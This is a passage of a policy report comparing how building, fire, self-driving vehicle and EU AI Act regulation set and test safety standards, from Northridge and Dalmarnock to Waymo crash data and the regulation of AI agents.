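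Competent practice is harder to write into a contract. Even fire engineering, which has degrees and published guidelines, had not fully settled what competent practice was. After Lacrosse, the Warren Centre's *The Final Report*, from an Australian project on the profession, still called for a proper definition of the fire safety engineer's role. Assessors of AI agents have no common qualification or register, and no agreed set of tests that a careful assessor must run. A court could still decide that an assessor's method was unreasonable, but it would have no equivalent of clause C1.12(f) to compare the method with.

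## Approval by computer model: earthquakes and fires

On 17 January 1994 an earthquake in the Northridge district of Los Angeles cracked the joints of steel-framed buildings that many engineers had thought almost invulnerable. The building code had prescribed these joints. American engineers have since moved towards setting a maximum acceptable probability of collapse and using computer models to check designs against it. Fire engineers also use computer models, but have had more trouble getting them to agree.

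### The joint that the code required

At these joints, builders welded the top and bottom of each beam to the column and bolted the middle. Engineers expected the steel near the joint to bend in a strong earthquake and absorb energy without breaking. The code therefore let them design these frames for only a fraction of the force that an unbending frame would have to resist.

The rule was prescriptive but allowed exceptions. Hamburger and Malley (2019), in *Welded Steel Moment Resisting Frames*, explain that the 1988 code required this joint unless an engineer proved that another would perform adequately and designed it for forces 25 per cent higher. The evidence for the standard joint was limited. Researchers had published laboratory tests in 1972, and later earthquakes had shaken the big cities only moderately. Engineers made cursory inspections afterwards and mostly saw no damage. They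 found a few fractures in 1971 and 1989, but nobody understood what these meant or publicised them.

In the Northridge earthquake, many steel-frame joints snapped instead of bending. The damage was easy to miss because ceilings and fireproofing covered the joints, and many of the buildings looked fine. At Santa Clarita City Hall, an engineer opened a ceiling and a broken bolt fell on his head. Inspectors eventually found visible fractures in more than 20 buildings, and in a few, more than half the joints were damaged. *State of the Art Report on Past Performance of Steel Moment-Frame Buildings*, by Reis and Bonowitz, reports that some of these buildings had experienced weaker shaking than their designers had allowed for. The damaged frames met the code's basic aim by not collapsing, but repairs were expensive, and at least one owner found it more practical to demolish.

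An emergency amendment removed the joint from the code and required engineers to show by testing that whatever joint they chose would work. Hamburger and Malley say this performance standard made such frames impractical for new buildings. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) then backed a $12 million research programme, which traced the failures to the shape of the joint, poor welding, weak inspection and badly controlled materials. The findings led to a new standard that lists "prequalified" joints. Engineers could again follow a prescriptive rule, now backed by far better evidence, which few developers could have afforded to gather for a single building.

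Because the rule was uniform, it put the same defect into buildings all over the western United States, but officials could also withdraw the joint with one amendment. When walls began to leak in New Zealand, officials there had no such rule to amend.

### Putting a number on collapse

Older American codes were meant to prevent collapse but didn't specify an acceptable probability of it. The American Society of Civil Engineers publishes ASCE 7, the standard for design loads that most American building codes adopt. STRUCTURE magazine (2015) reports that the 2010 edition was the first to include acceptable probabilities of collapse, in its commentary. FEMA's *Improving Performance of Buildings in Very High-Seismic Regions* (2024) gives the figures in the 2022 edition, which are slightly stricter for important buildings.

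| Type of building | 2010 limit | 2022 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Most buildings | 10% | 10% |
| Buildings where a failure would endanger many people, such as large schools | 6% | 5% |
| Essential buildings, such as hospitals | 3% | 2.5% |

These are the chances of collapse in the "maximum considered earthquake", the strongest shaking that the standard requires engineers to consider at a given site. Stronger earthquakes are possible, but most buildings will never experience even this level of shaking.

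A second figure is the chance that an earthquake of any strength will make a building collapse during its life. NEHRP's *New “Risk-Targeted” Seismic Maps Introduced into Building Codes* (2012), a bulletin from the federal earthquake programme, puts this at about 1 per cent in 50 years, or roughly one in 5,000 each year. To calculate this for a site, scientists estimate how often each strength of shaking will occur there. They multiply each frequency by the chance that such shaking would make the building collapse, then add up the results. If the total is too high, they raise the strength of shaking that engineers must design for.

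Earlier maps were mostly based on shaking that was equally rare everywhere, which left buildings in some regions more likely to collapse than in others. The new maps cut design forces by as much as 30 per cent around the New Madrid fault zone in the central United States and along the coasts of South Carolina and Oregon, and raised them by about 20 per cent around Sacramento.

NEHRP notes that a 1 per cent risk is about the level already achieved under the old maps in the western states. The target largely quantified existing practice, so nobody had to persuade the public that it was the right amount of risk.

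### How engineers estimate the chance of collapse

FEMA published a standard method, called P-695, in 2009. Speicher, Dukes and Wong (2020), in *Collapse Risk of Steel Special Moment Frames per FEMA P695*, applied it to six steel-framed designs of four, eight and 16 storeys:

1. They built a computer model of each frame in which joints and columns could bend, weaken and fail.
2. They shook the model with 22 pairs of recordings from real earthquakes, increasing the strength step by step until it collapsed.
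3. They found the strength of shaking at which half the recordings caused a collapse, and divided it by the strength of the maximum considered earthquake. The result is the collapse margin ratio.
4. They adjusted this ratio for the mix of fast and slow vibrations in the recordings, and compared it with the ratio needed to meet the target.

The target is 10 per cent for a group of designs, but the method accepts up to 20 per cent for an individual one.

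The ratio needed depends on how uncertain the engineers are. The method assumes that the strength of shaking needed to cause collapse follows a lognormal distribution with spread β. To keep the chance of collapse to 10 per cent or less, the adjusted ratio must be at least e^(1.28β), which is about 1.8 if β is 0.45 and about 2.5 if β is 0.70. Speicher and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty values rest largely on judgement, so whether a frame with a ratio of 2 passes could depend on that judgement.

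The six frames generally met the target, but in earlier work four of them had failed a detailed assessment under ASCE 41, another performance standard, originally written for existing buildings. Speicher and colleagues conclude that ASCE 41 is too strict. They may well be right, but two respected methods still produced opposite results for the same designs.

When a building code has a stated target, researchers can find out if the code is missing it. FEMA analysed about 800 model buildings and found that the chance of collapse rose with the strength of shaking, even though the code requires stronger buildings where stronger shaking is likely. In the most dangerous regions, where about 43 million people live or work, the chance of collapse could exceed 10 per cent. Stronger shaking makes a building sway further, but making the building stronger does little to increase how far it can sway before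 it falls. FEMA suggested requiring still more strength, and warned that doing nothing would mean accepting a higher risk in these places.

Any change will take years. NIBS's *Mitigate Seismic Risk Through Earthquake Resistant Buildings* lists the problem among the topics for the 2026 edition of the national recommendations. EERI's *2026 NEHRP Recommended Seismic Provisions* says that edition is expected to feed into ASCE 7 in 2028 and the model building code in 2030.

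The models may also be wrong. The Applied Technology Council's *Report Highlights* describes how earlier studies predicted far more collapses among low, stiff buildings than real earthquakes had caused. Researchers removed the discrepancy with better models, some of which counted the strength of parts that designers usually ignore, such as interior walls. They could do this because they had records of how such buildings had performed. FEMA says there are too few records from American buildings under very strong shaking to check the newer warning the same way. Most laboratory tests also stop before the point where a whole building would collapse.

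### Approving a tower in San Francisco

A prescriptive code written for ordinary buildings can work poorly for skyscrapers. The Los Angeles building department's *Alternative Design Procedure for Seismic Analysis and Design of Tall Buildings* warns that general rules may produce tall buildings that are "less optimal and less safe". San Francisco's code required the tallest buildings to have two systems to resist sideways forces, but many developers wanted to use only one. ENR's *San Francisco Seismic Guidelines Could Become a National Model* (2007) reports that the city stopped reviewing performance-based high-rise designs until it approved guidance in June 2007.

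The current procedure is in San Francisco Department of Building Inspection's *Requirements and Guidelines for the Seismic Design of New Tall Buildings* (2008), which the city has since updated. It covers new buildings more than 160 feet (49 metres) high that depart from the prescriptive earthquake rules. The engineer starts by listing every departure, then makes three checks:

- **The ordinary code.** The design must follow all the other prescriptive rules, including those on minimum strength and stiffness.
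- **A moderate earthquake.** Under shaking with a 50 per cent chance of occurring in 30 years, the structure may suffer only minor, repairable damage.
- **The maximum considered earthquake.** The engineer shakes a three-dimensional model with at least seven pairs of ground motions. Averaged over these runs, no storey may lean by more than 3 per cent of its height, which is 12 cm for a storey four metres high. Parts that could fail suddenly, such as columns, need an extra margin.

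An independent engineer then reviews the list of departures, the model and the results. This **peer review** ends with a written statement that, in the reviewer's professional opinion, the structure is equivalent to one that follows the prescriptive rules. The head of the department makes the final decision.

The department holds the contracts with the reviewers, so a developer can't choose a lenient one. San Francisco Department of Building Inspection (2022) asked to raise the limit on these contracts from $2 million to $9.5 million over nine years, or about $1 million a year. That is modest for a city building skyscrapers, but it excludes what developers pay their own engineers to prepare the evidence.

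The procedure does not directly measure whether a tower meets the 10 per cent target, and seven simulated earthquakes would be far too few to do so. A tower with a 10 per cent chance of collapsing in each one would still survive all seven 48 per cent of the time (0.9^7). The city relies mainly on two proxies, the strength of individual parts and the limits on how far the tower may lean. The reviewer compares the result with what the old rules would have produced.

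P-695 would not solve this for the tallest towers. Applied Technology Council's *Erratum* (2010) restricts the method to buildings of up to about 20 to 40 storeys, depending on the structure, because very tall buildings respond differently and the recordings contain too little of the slow shaking that affects them most. The city's guidance quotes structural engineers' warning that their ability to predict how a particular building will perform "is limited and subject to a number of uncertainties".

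### The Millennium Tower

The Millennium Tower, a 58-storey block of luxury flats, opened in San Francisco in 2009. Before construction, and before the current guidance existed, the city had asked independent structural engineers to review the tower's earthquake design. The tower is a heavy concrete building on a thick slab, supported by more than 900 piles driven into dense sand. Under the sand is a deep layer of clay, and bedrock is more than 200 feet (60 metres) down.

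The tower's engineers had expected it to sink by no more than about 6 inches (15 cm). By 2016, when the problem became public, it had sunk about 16 inches (41 cm) and was leaning because it had sunk unevenly. The developer blamed the builders of a transit station next door for pumping out groundwater, while the station's owners blamed the tower's foundations.

The reviewers were experts in how structures behave in earthquakes. The review did not include a soil specialist, who was needed to predict how far the clay would compress under the tower's weight. Engineers who examined the tower for the city in 2017 concluded that the sinking had not seriously weakened it against earthquakes, so the original reviewers may have assessed its earthquake safety correctly. A peer reviewer, like an outside assessor of an AI model, can vouch only for what the assignment covers. At Lacrosse, the defence that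 the work fell outside the assignment failed because the fire engineer had promised a full assessment.

Ronald Hamburger, who co-wrote the account of Northridge above, designed the repair. The first plan was to install 52 new piles down to bedrock along two sides of the tower. Contractors stopped work in August 2021 because the tower had sunk about another inch during the repair and was leaning further. By 2022 its top was more than two feet (60 cm) out of line. The engineers cut the number of piles to 18, and the contractors finished in 2023. The repair cost about $100 million, more than ten times the spending limit the city later sought for nine years of peer reviews.

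San Francisco's earthquake guidance still covers foundations only as they affect how the building responds to shaking. However, the title of the city's separate bulletin on design review now includes geotechnical engineering, the study of soil and foundations, as listed in the San Francisco Department of Building Inspection's *Administrative Bulletins*.

### Predicting a fire in Glasgow

Researchers cannot produce an earthquake to test a finished tower, but they can set fire to a flat, as they did in 2006 in a high-rise block in Dalmarnock, Glasgow. Rein, Jahn and Torero, in *Modelling of the Growth Phase of Dalmarnock Fire Test One*, describe two identical concrete rooms, each 3.5 by 4.75 metres and 2.5 metres high, with real household furniture. The researchers installed enough instruments to produce the most spatially detailed measurements of any fire experiment up to then.

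Before the first fire, seven teams tried to predict it by running their own simulations, working from the same detailed description of the room and its contents and without seeing any results. Such blind tests were rare, and earlier ones had used simpler fires in which flames did not spread between pieces of furniture and windows did not break.

*Round-robin study of a priori modelling predictions of the Dalmarnock Fire Test* (Rein, Torero and colleagues, 2009) reports that the predictions differed widely from one another and from the measurements. The teams were especially poor at predicting how fast the fire would grow. Since they all had the same description, much of the variation must have come from their own choices, such as how to represent burning furniture.

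In later work that used the measurements, Rein and colleagues ran further laboratory tests to reconstruct how much heat the fire had released, then adjusted the uncertain parts of their model. The adjusted model's errors were 10 to 50 per cent for the average temperature in the layer of hot smoke below the ceiling, and 20 to 200 per cent for temperatures at particular points. If the true temperature were 600°C, the limit in the English wall test, a 50 per cent error would mean a prediction of 300°C or 900°C.

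So modellers could reproduce the fire fairly well on average once they knew a lot about what had happened. An authority approving a building has no such measurements, because the building has not burned.

Dalmarnock was a hard test, and it tested the models of 2006 on a single fire. Fire engineers also don't usually need to predict exactly how a sofa will burn, because they can assume a severe fire and check whether people could still get out. May describes an American fire code that requires designers to consider eight scenarios. Assuming a fire reduces the need to predict how it will grow, but it makes the result depend heavily on which fires the engineer assumes and how severe they are.

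### Why the two fields differ

Earthquake engineers have an easier physical problem in one respect. The shaking comes from outside the building, so they can apply a recording of a real earthquake to any model. A fire develops inside the building and feeds on what it heats, so fire engineers have to predict the load as well as its effects, and a small early error can grow as the fire does. The Dalmarnock modellers did better when they could reconstruct the fire's heat from evidence.

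Earthquake engineers also share more of their inputs than fire engineers do. They take the strength of shaking from national maps, use a common set of earthquake recordings, and can set the properties of steel joints with equations fitted to a large collection of laboratory tests. They also have agreed limits, such as San Francisco's 3 per cent limit on lean. Two engineers can still disagree about a model, but a reviewer can check it against these shared inputs and limits. The teams at Dalmarnock had the same description of the room but no such agreement on how to turn it into a simulation.

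Human behaviour is a further difficulty for fire models. An earthquake engineer has largely succeeded if the building stays up, but a fire engineer needs residents to wake, notice the danger and leave in time. May cites Vincent Brannigan, a persistent critic of fire models, who argues that this behaviour may be largely unpredictable.

None of this proves that the earthquake models are accurate, because engineers who share data and methods tend to share mistakes too, as they did with the steel joint before 1994. Fire modelling looks worse partly because the Dalmarnock researchers tested it blind against a realistic fire. A San Francisco tower will not face an equivalent test until a major earthquake, by which time thousands of people may be living and working in towers approved the same way. Shared methods make it much easier to check whether an engineer has followed good practice, but the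 practice itself still has to be tested against real buildings.

### Naming an acceptable risk

Better fire models would not determine how many deaths are acceptable. In the 1996 survey that May cites, only 20 per cent of American code officials were comfortable giving such a number. The fire code with eight scenarios makes protecting life a central goal, but it does not specify how much loss of life is tolerable or how much builders should spend to prevent it.

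Earthquake engineers used a less uncomfortable number. Their targets refer to collapsing buildings instead of dead people, and the 1 per cent figure matched what codes in the western states had already achieved. But if the maximum considered earthquake struck 1,000 ordinary buildings that only just met the standard, about 100 would be expected to collapse. Officials might have been just as reluctant to approve the target if it had been put that way. The survey is thirty years old and was about deaths, so it can't show what officials would think of a collapse target today.

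If the rules don't set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, somebody still has to choose how severe a fire to assume and how much spare time to allow for escape. May observes that fire engineers then set the standard in practice, through their own expertise and their understanding of what other engineers do. Their choices imply some level of risk to the residents, but neither the residents nor the officials who approve the building can compare it with a publicly agreed level.

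## Self-driving vehicles: an outcome standard in use

Regulators of self-driving vehicles compare them with human drivers, whose risks the public already accepts, so they have partly avoided having to name an acceptable number of deaths. This comparison is probably the most developed outcome standard for machines that act alone, and one company has now driven enough miles to test much of it.

### Britain: careful and competent drivers

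Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must authorise a vehicle before it can drive itself on British roads without a human monitoring it. The vehicle must be able to travel "safely", meaning to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally", meaning with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. These terms are as general as the English duty to "adequately resist" fire, so the Act also requires a statement of safety principles to guide authorisation. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make the roads safer than they would be without those vehicles.

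The government's law reform bodies had also considered using the average driver as the standard, or a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault. *Automated vehicles* (Department for Transport, 2026) explains that a careful and competent driver is safer than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted an even higher standard. Industry respondents objected that nobody had defined such a standard or could measure it.

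The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Britain has too few self-driving vehicles to produce enough data soon. Risk varies between types of road, and some police forces' collision records are unreliable. Collision figures also arrive too late to help the transport secretary decide whether to authorise a new vehicle.

The draft statement instead has ten principles, mostly about behaviour. Vehicles should anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, behave predictably and stay within the limits of their design. Officials can check these behaviours in simulation, on test tracks and on roads, much as an examiner checks a learner. Dutch officials are considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping, in which the benchmark is a human driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

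The Act sets an outcome, but authorisation will rely on a proxy test. The department assumes that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe overall as those drivers. This is plausible, but a driving test works for people partly because examiners know the sorts of mistakes learners make, and software can fail in ways no learner would. The Act provides a later check by requiring an annual report on how safely authorised vehicles have performed.

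This system is not yet running. The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026, and the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) expects the final statement to go to Parliament in 2027.

### The UN regulation: a safety case and an audit

A United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. It too uses the competent and careful human driver as its standard. The manufacturer must provide:

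- a **safety case**, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use
- a safety management system for the vehicle's whole life, which auditors examine
- evidence that its simulations and other tests are credible
- monitoring and reports on how the vehicles perform in use.

This combines a performance standard with management-based rules. Minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) record that the rules rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks. Under the draft, authorities could also demand demonstrations, audits or further tests, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

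Manufacturers may also help define "competent and careful". In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it had applied the phrase. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), manufacturers could use a comparison with a model of a reference driver, a list of behaviours, or other methods. This flexibility is useful while the science is still developing. But two companies could then hold their vehicles to different standards of human driving, and an approval authority would need experts able to tell whether either standard was too easy to meet. England's building regulator struggled to find enough people for similar work.

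The rules come in two legal forms. The first, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries where an authority approves vehicle types before sale. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), it takes effect six months after 30 July 2026 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object. The second, a global technical regulation, is for countries with other systems, and each country must still write it into its own law.

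### The United States: rules for the car, reports on the driver

The United States is one of those countries. Its manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates and orders recalls afterwards. Some of these standards are performance tests, such as the crash tests for air bags. Others prescribe equipment for a human driver, such as mirrors and a foot-operated brake. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) describes a review of how 81 standards apply to vehicles with unusual designs, particularly driverless ones.

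Prescriptive federal rules cover the parts of a vehicle that regulators already knew how to describe, such as the brake pedal, but no federal standard sets how safely a driverless system must drive. A company may therefore need an exemption to remove the brake pedal, but it needs no federal approval to put self-driving software in an ordinary car (some states require permits).

The main federal check on how self-driving vehicles drive is a duty to report crashes, which NHTSA introduced in 2021. In 2026 the agency asked to renew it for three years with lighter requirements (NHTSA, 2026). In January, NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) invited comments on the draft UN rules, partly to find out whether they conflicted with American standards. In October the agency gave the UN working group a list of possible chapters on driverless systems, including one on safety cases, according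 to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The United States supported the UN rules, but they don't bind American manufacturers unless the government adopts them.

### How many miles would prove it?

Suppose a vehicle has a probability *p* of a fatal crash in each mile. If the miles are independent, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is very close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below *p*, a regulator needs a clean record so long that a vehicle with rate *p* would achieve it only 5 per cent of the time:

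e^(−*pn*) = 0.05, so *pn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *n* ≈ 3/*p*.

The 300,000 payments in the first section come from the same formula. At the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, the formula gives 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the annual rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014. At 1.4, the requirement falls to about 214 million miles.

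If a fleet drives 7.14 million miles without a death, the upper limit on its death rate is 3 divided by 7.14 million, or about 0.42 per million miles. That is 42 per 100 million miles, nearly 40 times the human rate, so a record that short provides almost no evidence about deaths. The same paper gives the limit as about 0.42 per 100 million miles, which is too low by a factor of 100.

The test is also hard to pass. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 95 per cent chance of failing, because a single death in 275 million miles counts as failure. If the regulator allowed one death, a fleet would need to drive about 435 million miles to give the same confidence. To show that it was twice as safe as human drivers, it would need to drive 550 million miles without a death.

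Regulators and companies can shorten the task in three ways, one of which is to count more common events. The table applies the formula to human crash rates from *Safety Impact*, the American robotaxi company Waymo's page of crash data. The death rate covers the whole country and counts people killed, while the other rates cover city streets where Waymo operates and count vehicles in crashes.

| Event | Human rate | Miles needed without one |
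|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million |
| Crash in which an airbag inflates | 1.61 per million miles | 1.9 million |
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 per million miles | 0.8 million |

However, minor injuries are only a proxy for deaths. A vehicle could avoid hundreds of low-speed collisions and still make a rare, fatal mistake at high speed.

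Simulation helps by presenting dangerous situations much more often than they occur on the road. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It showed six of the 14 driving skills they tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human. The tests also uncovered previously unknown failures in dangerous situations. A system this bad is easy to rule out, but a good one is harder to assess in simulation, because small errors in the simulated traffic could matter more than the difference between the system and a human driver. The fire modellers at Dalmarnock got the fire badly wrong even with a detailed description of the one room they were modelling.

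Companies can also collect evidence from ordinary use, as the British and UN rules require. Waymo, which has the largest fleet, had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by March 2026, according to Quartz (2026), and 271.3 million by June. At that pace, Waymo would drive 275 million miles in about 16 months. But the public is exposed to the risk while the evidence accumulates, and the software changes in the meantime. Waymo combines the results from all its software versions, so a long record doesn't prove that the latest one is safe.

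### What the fleets' crash records show

Nearly all the published evidence on crash rates comes from Waymo's fleet, and Waymo supplied the data for all the studies below. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the 2024 and 2025 studies, both by Kusano and colleagues. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the results of the insurance study.

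| Study | Driverless miles | Comparison group | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash reports, 2024 | 7.1 million | Human crash rates from earlier research | 80% for crashes with injuries, 55% for crashes reported to police |
| Crash reports, 2025 | 56.7 million | Average drivers in the same areas | 85% for crashes with serious injuries |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | All drivers, and drivers of newer cars | 92% and 90% for injury claims |
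| Waymo's web page, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Average drivers in the same areas | 82% for crashes with injuries, 95% for those with serious injuries or deaths |

For the latest figures, Waymo compared the crashes it must report to NHTSA with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same counties and on the same types of street. It gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. It counted every crash in which one of its vehicles hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault. It also raised the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that are never reported to police.

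The difference is too large to be luck. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where average drivers would have had 58. A count as small as three can vary by chance, but even nine crashes would be about 85 per cent fewer than 58.

A more serious worry is that the comparison may be biased. Waymo's cars are new, but the insurance study found nearly the same reduction when it compared them with newer human-driven cars. Robotaxis sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure, but crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle also fell by 82 per cent, and Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside. Waymo could not adjust for time of day, because nobody records how many miles people drive at each hour. None of these problems seems big enough to explain a reduction of more than four-fifths.

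*Where ADS Crashes Differ* provides a partial check by comparing the types of crashes that driverless and human-driven vehicles have, using reports from every American operator between 2021 and 2024. It doesn't use mileage figures, so it can't show which vehicles crash more often. But intersection and single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes, which fits the large reductions Kusano and colleagues found for both. The reduction is much smaller for rear-end crashes. In Waymo's latest data, 88 of these caused injuries, compared with 169 expected from human drivers.

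The results cover city streets in five warm American metropolitan areas, with no motorways and little snow. They also cover only one company, and the Michigan tests show that another driving system can be much worse. Even for Waymo, the effect on deaths is still unknown. The company includes fatal crashes in its serious-injury figures but says it hasn't driven enough miles to judge them separately.

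These studies don't test the British standard of a careful and competent driver either, because they compare Waymo with average drivers. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated. Waymo can compare its software with a model of an alert driver, but only in simulation. The size of the reduction is still some evidence that Waymo meets the standard, because careful and competent drivers would have to be in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than average drivers to match Waymo on the roads it uses.

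### The ambulance in Austin

In early March 2026, a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. The Verge Today, in *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026), points out that such incidents rarely appear in the data that companies must report. Waymo's injury figures count only injuries from crashes, so they do not reflect how often its cars block ambulances without a collision.

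The crash statistics had the same gap as the test for child-resistant medicine bottles, which didn't measure whether adults put the cap back on. Regulators can close this gap with a more specific rule. Britain's draft principles require vehicles to detect emergency services and respond safely to their instructions, and NHTSA's October list includes a possible chapter on the subject. An official could test compliance on a track in an afternoon with an ambulance and a police officer. But someone has to think of a situation before regulators can write a rule for it, and that is much easier after the situation has occurred.

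### Should every AI agent match a human?

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, propose extending the comparison well beyond driving. They argue that the most workable standard for an AI system is that it perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation, and they cite the British Act as a precedent. (Microsoft funded the research.)

Their argument starts with duties such as "reasonable care". A judge can decide whether a person took reasonable care by imagining themselves in that person's place, but can't do this for an AI system. Comparing the system with a human gives the court a familiar test, because other professionals can testify about what a competent person would have done. It also leaves firms with roughly the risk they already carry, since any employer accepts that an employee may go rogue. Reed and colleagues allow some exceptions.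 For example, society might accept a diagnostic system slightly worse than a specialist if specialists were scarce and patients got answers much sooner.

Reed and colleagues don't think strict outcome duties remove the need for such a standard. In data protection and British financial services, a firm that fails to achieve the required result has in theory breached its duty, whatever the reason. In practice, regulators are more lenient with firms that followed official guidance or had good systems for managing risk. Reed and colleagues conclude that this reduces the duty to something like due diligence, so someone still has to judge whether the firm did enough.

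The difficulty is measuring human performance. Reed and colleagues say that where objective measures exist, as in reading medical scans, regulators could use them to set a minimum. But they admit that people have not agreed on such measures "for most human activities", and suggest relying on the judgement of human peers until better ones exist. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because peers can share a mistake. At Lacrosse, three surveyors defended an interpretation of the building code that was common in their profession but that the tribunal found unreasonable.

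Human and machine driving are unusually easy to compare because the task is the same, both can be measured in miles, and police have recorded human crashes for decades. An AI agent may do work that no person has done in the same way, such as checking thousands of invoices overnight. Every copy of the agent may also have the same flaw. A clerk who misreads one kind of invoice affects only the invoices that clerk handles, but an agent that makes the same error could repeat it at every company that uses it. An agent could therefore match a human's average error rate and still create a much larger risk of many failures at once, as happened when the standard steel joint cracked in many buildings during the Northridge earthquake.

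The standard also needs to specify which human the agent is compared with. An average clerk late on a Friday would be much easier for the payment agent to match than a careful accountant with time to telephone the supplier. Most companies probably don't know how often either would pay a forged invoice. A company could find out by giving its staff and the agent the same 10,000 invoices, with forgeries mixed in. If the agent made no mistakes, the 3/*p* rule would give 95 per cent confidence that its error rate on invoices like those was below about one in 3,300.

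## The EU AI Act applied to agents

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It holds AI systems it classes as high-risk to broad requirements, such as an "appropriate level of accuracy", and largely leaves firms to decide how to meet them. It does not use human performance as its standard. Lawmakers wrote the Act before AI agents were in wide use. Two legal analyses from 2026 argue that it suits agents poorly, and both are partly right.

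### A building code for software

The Act follows the pattern of EU product law, which covers goods from toys to pressure vessels. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. The Act's essential requirements bind the provider, the firm that puts a high-risk system on the market. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write harmonised standards that set out technical ways to meet those requirements. Once the European Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a **presumption of conformity**, which means authorities accept that the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. A provider can also prove compliance without following the standards.

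In the language of building codes, the AI Act's essential requirements are functional requirements, a cited standard is a deemed-to-comply solution, and any other method is an alternative solution. Following a cited standard earns a presumption of conformity, which gives firms less certainty than New Zealand's acceptable solutions, which councils must accept. It gives them more certainty than England's fire guidance gave builders, although many builders treated that guidance as law.

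Most agents fall outside these requirements. The Act classes a system as high-risk if it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, or if its intended use is in one of eight listed areas, including employment, education and border control. The payment agent from the first section would normally be in neither group, however much money it could lose, because paying invoices is not a listed use.

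### Which requirements are outcomes

The requirements on risk management, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness combine all three kinds of rule:

| Provision | What the provider must do | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | Identify and manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life | Management-based |
| Article 14(1) | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Performance standard |
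| Article 14(4) | Enable people to override the system's output and halt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure | Mostly prescriptive |
| Article 15(1) | Achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, consistently | Performance standard |
| Article 15(3) | State the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions | Prescriptive |

Articles 9, 14(4) and 15 of the EU AI Act each have limits. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users information. The controls in Article 14(4) apply "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 15 mentions backup systems, but only as one way to make a system robust.

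Article 15 also gives no figure for accuracy, just as English law gave none for how well a wall must "adequately resist" fire. The standards may not give one either. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the relevant standard sets out metrics and methods but no threshold that a system must reach before sale. New Zealand's lighting rule would be similar if it specified how to measure light but left out the minimum of 20 lux.

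### A recruitment agent goes on sale

Suppose a company sells an agent that reads job applications, ranks the candidates, arranges interviews and emails the people it rejects.

The recruitment agent is clearly high-risk, because Annex III of the Act lists recruitment. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026, and their examples include tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates, according to *Employment Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. Even if a human makes the final decision, a tool can be high-risk if it materially influences that decision (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*).

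Classification is harder for a general office agent that a manager uses to sort job applications. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that under the draft, such an agent counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if other materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. The draft addresses well the worry that providers could escape the Act by describing their agents vaguely, but it is not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

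If the provider has properly excluded recruitment and an employer uses the agent for it anyway, the employer may legally become the provider, with all of a provider's duties. The original provider must then normally share technical documents and known weaknesses with the employer and give it access for testing. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, waived this duty for providers who had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The employer would then have to prove that the agent was safe without any right under this rule to the evidence it needed.

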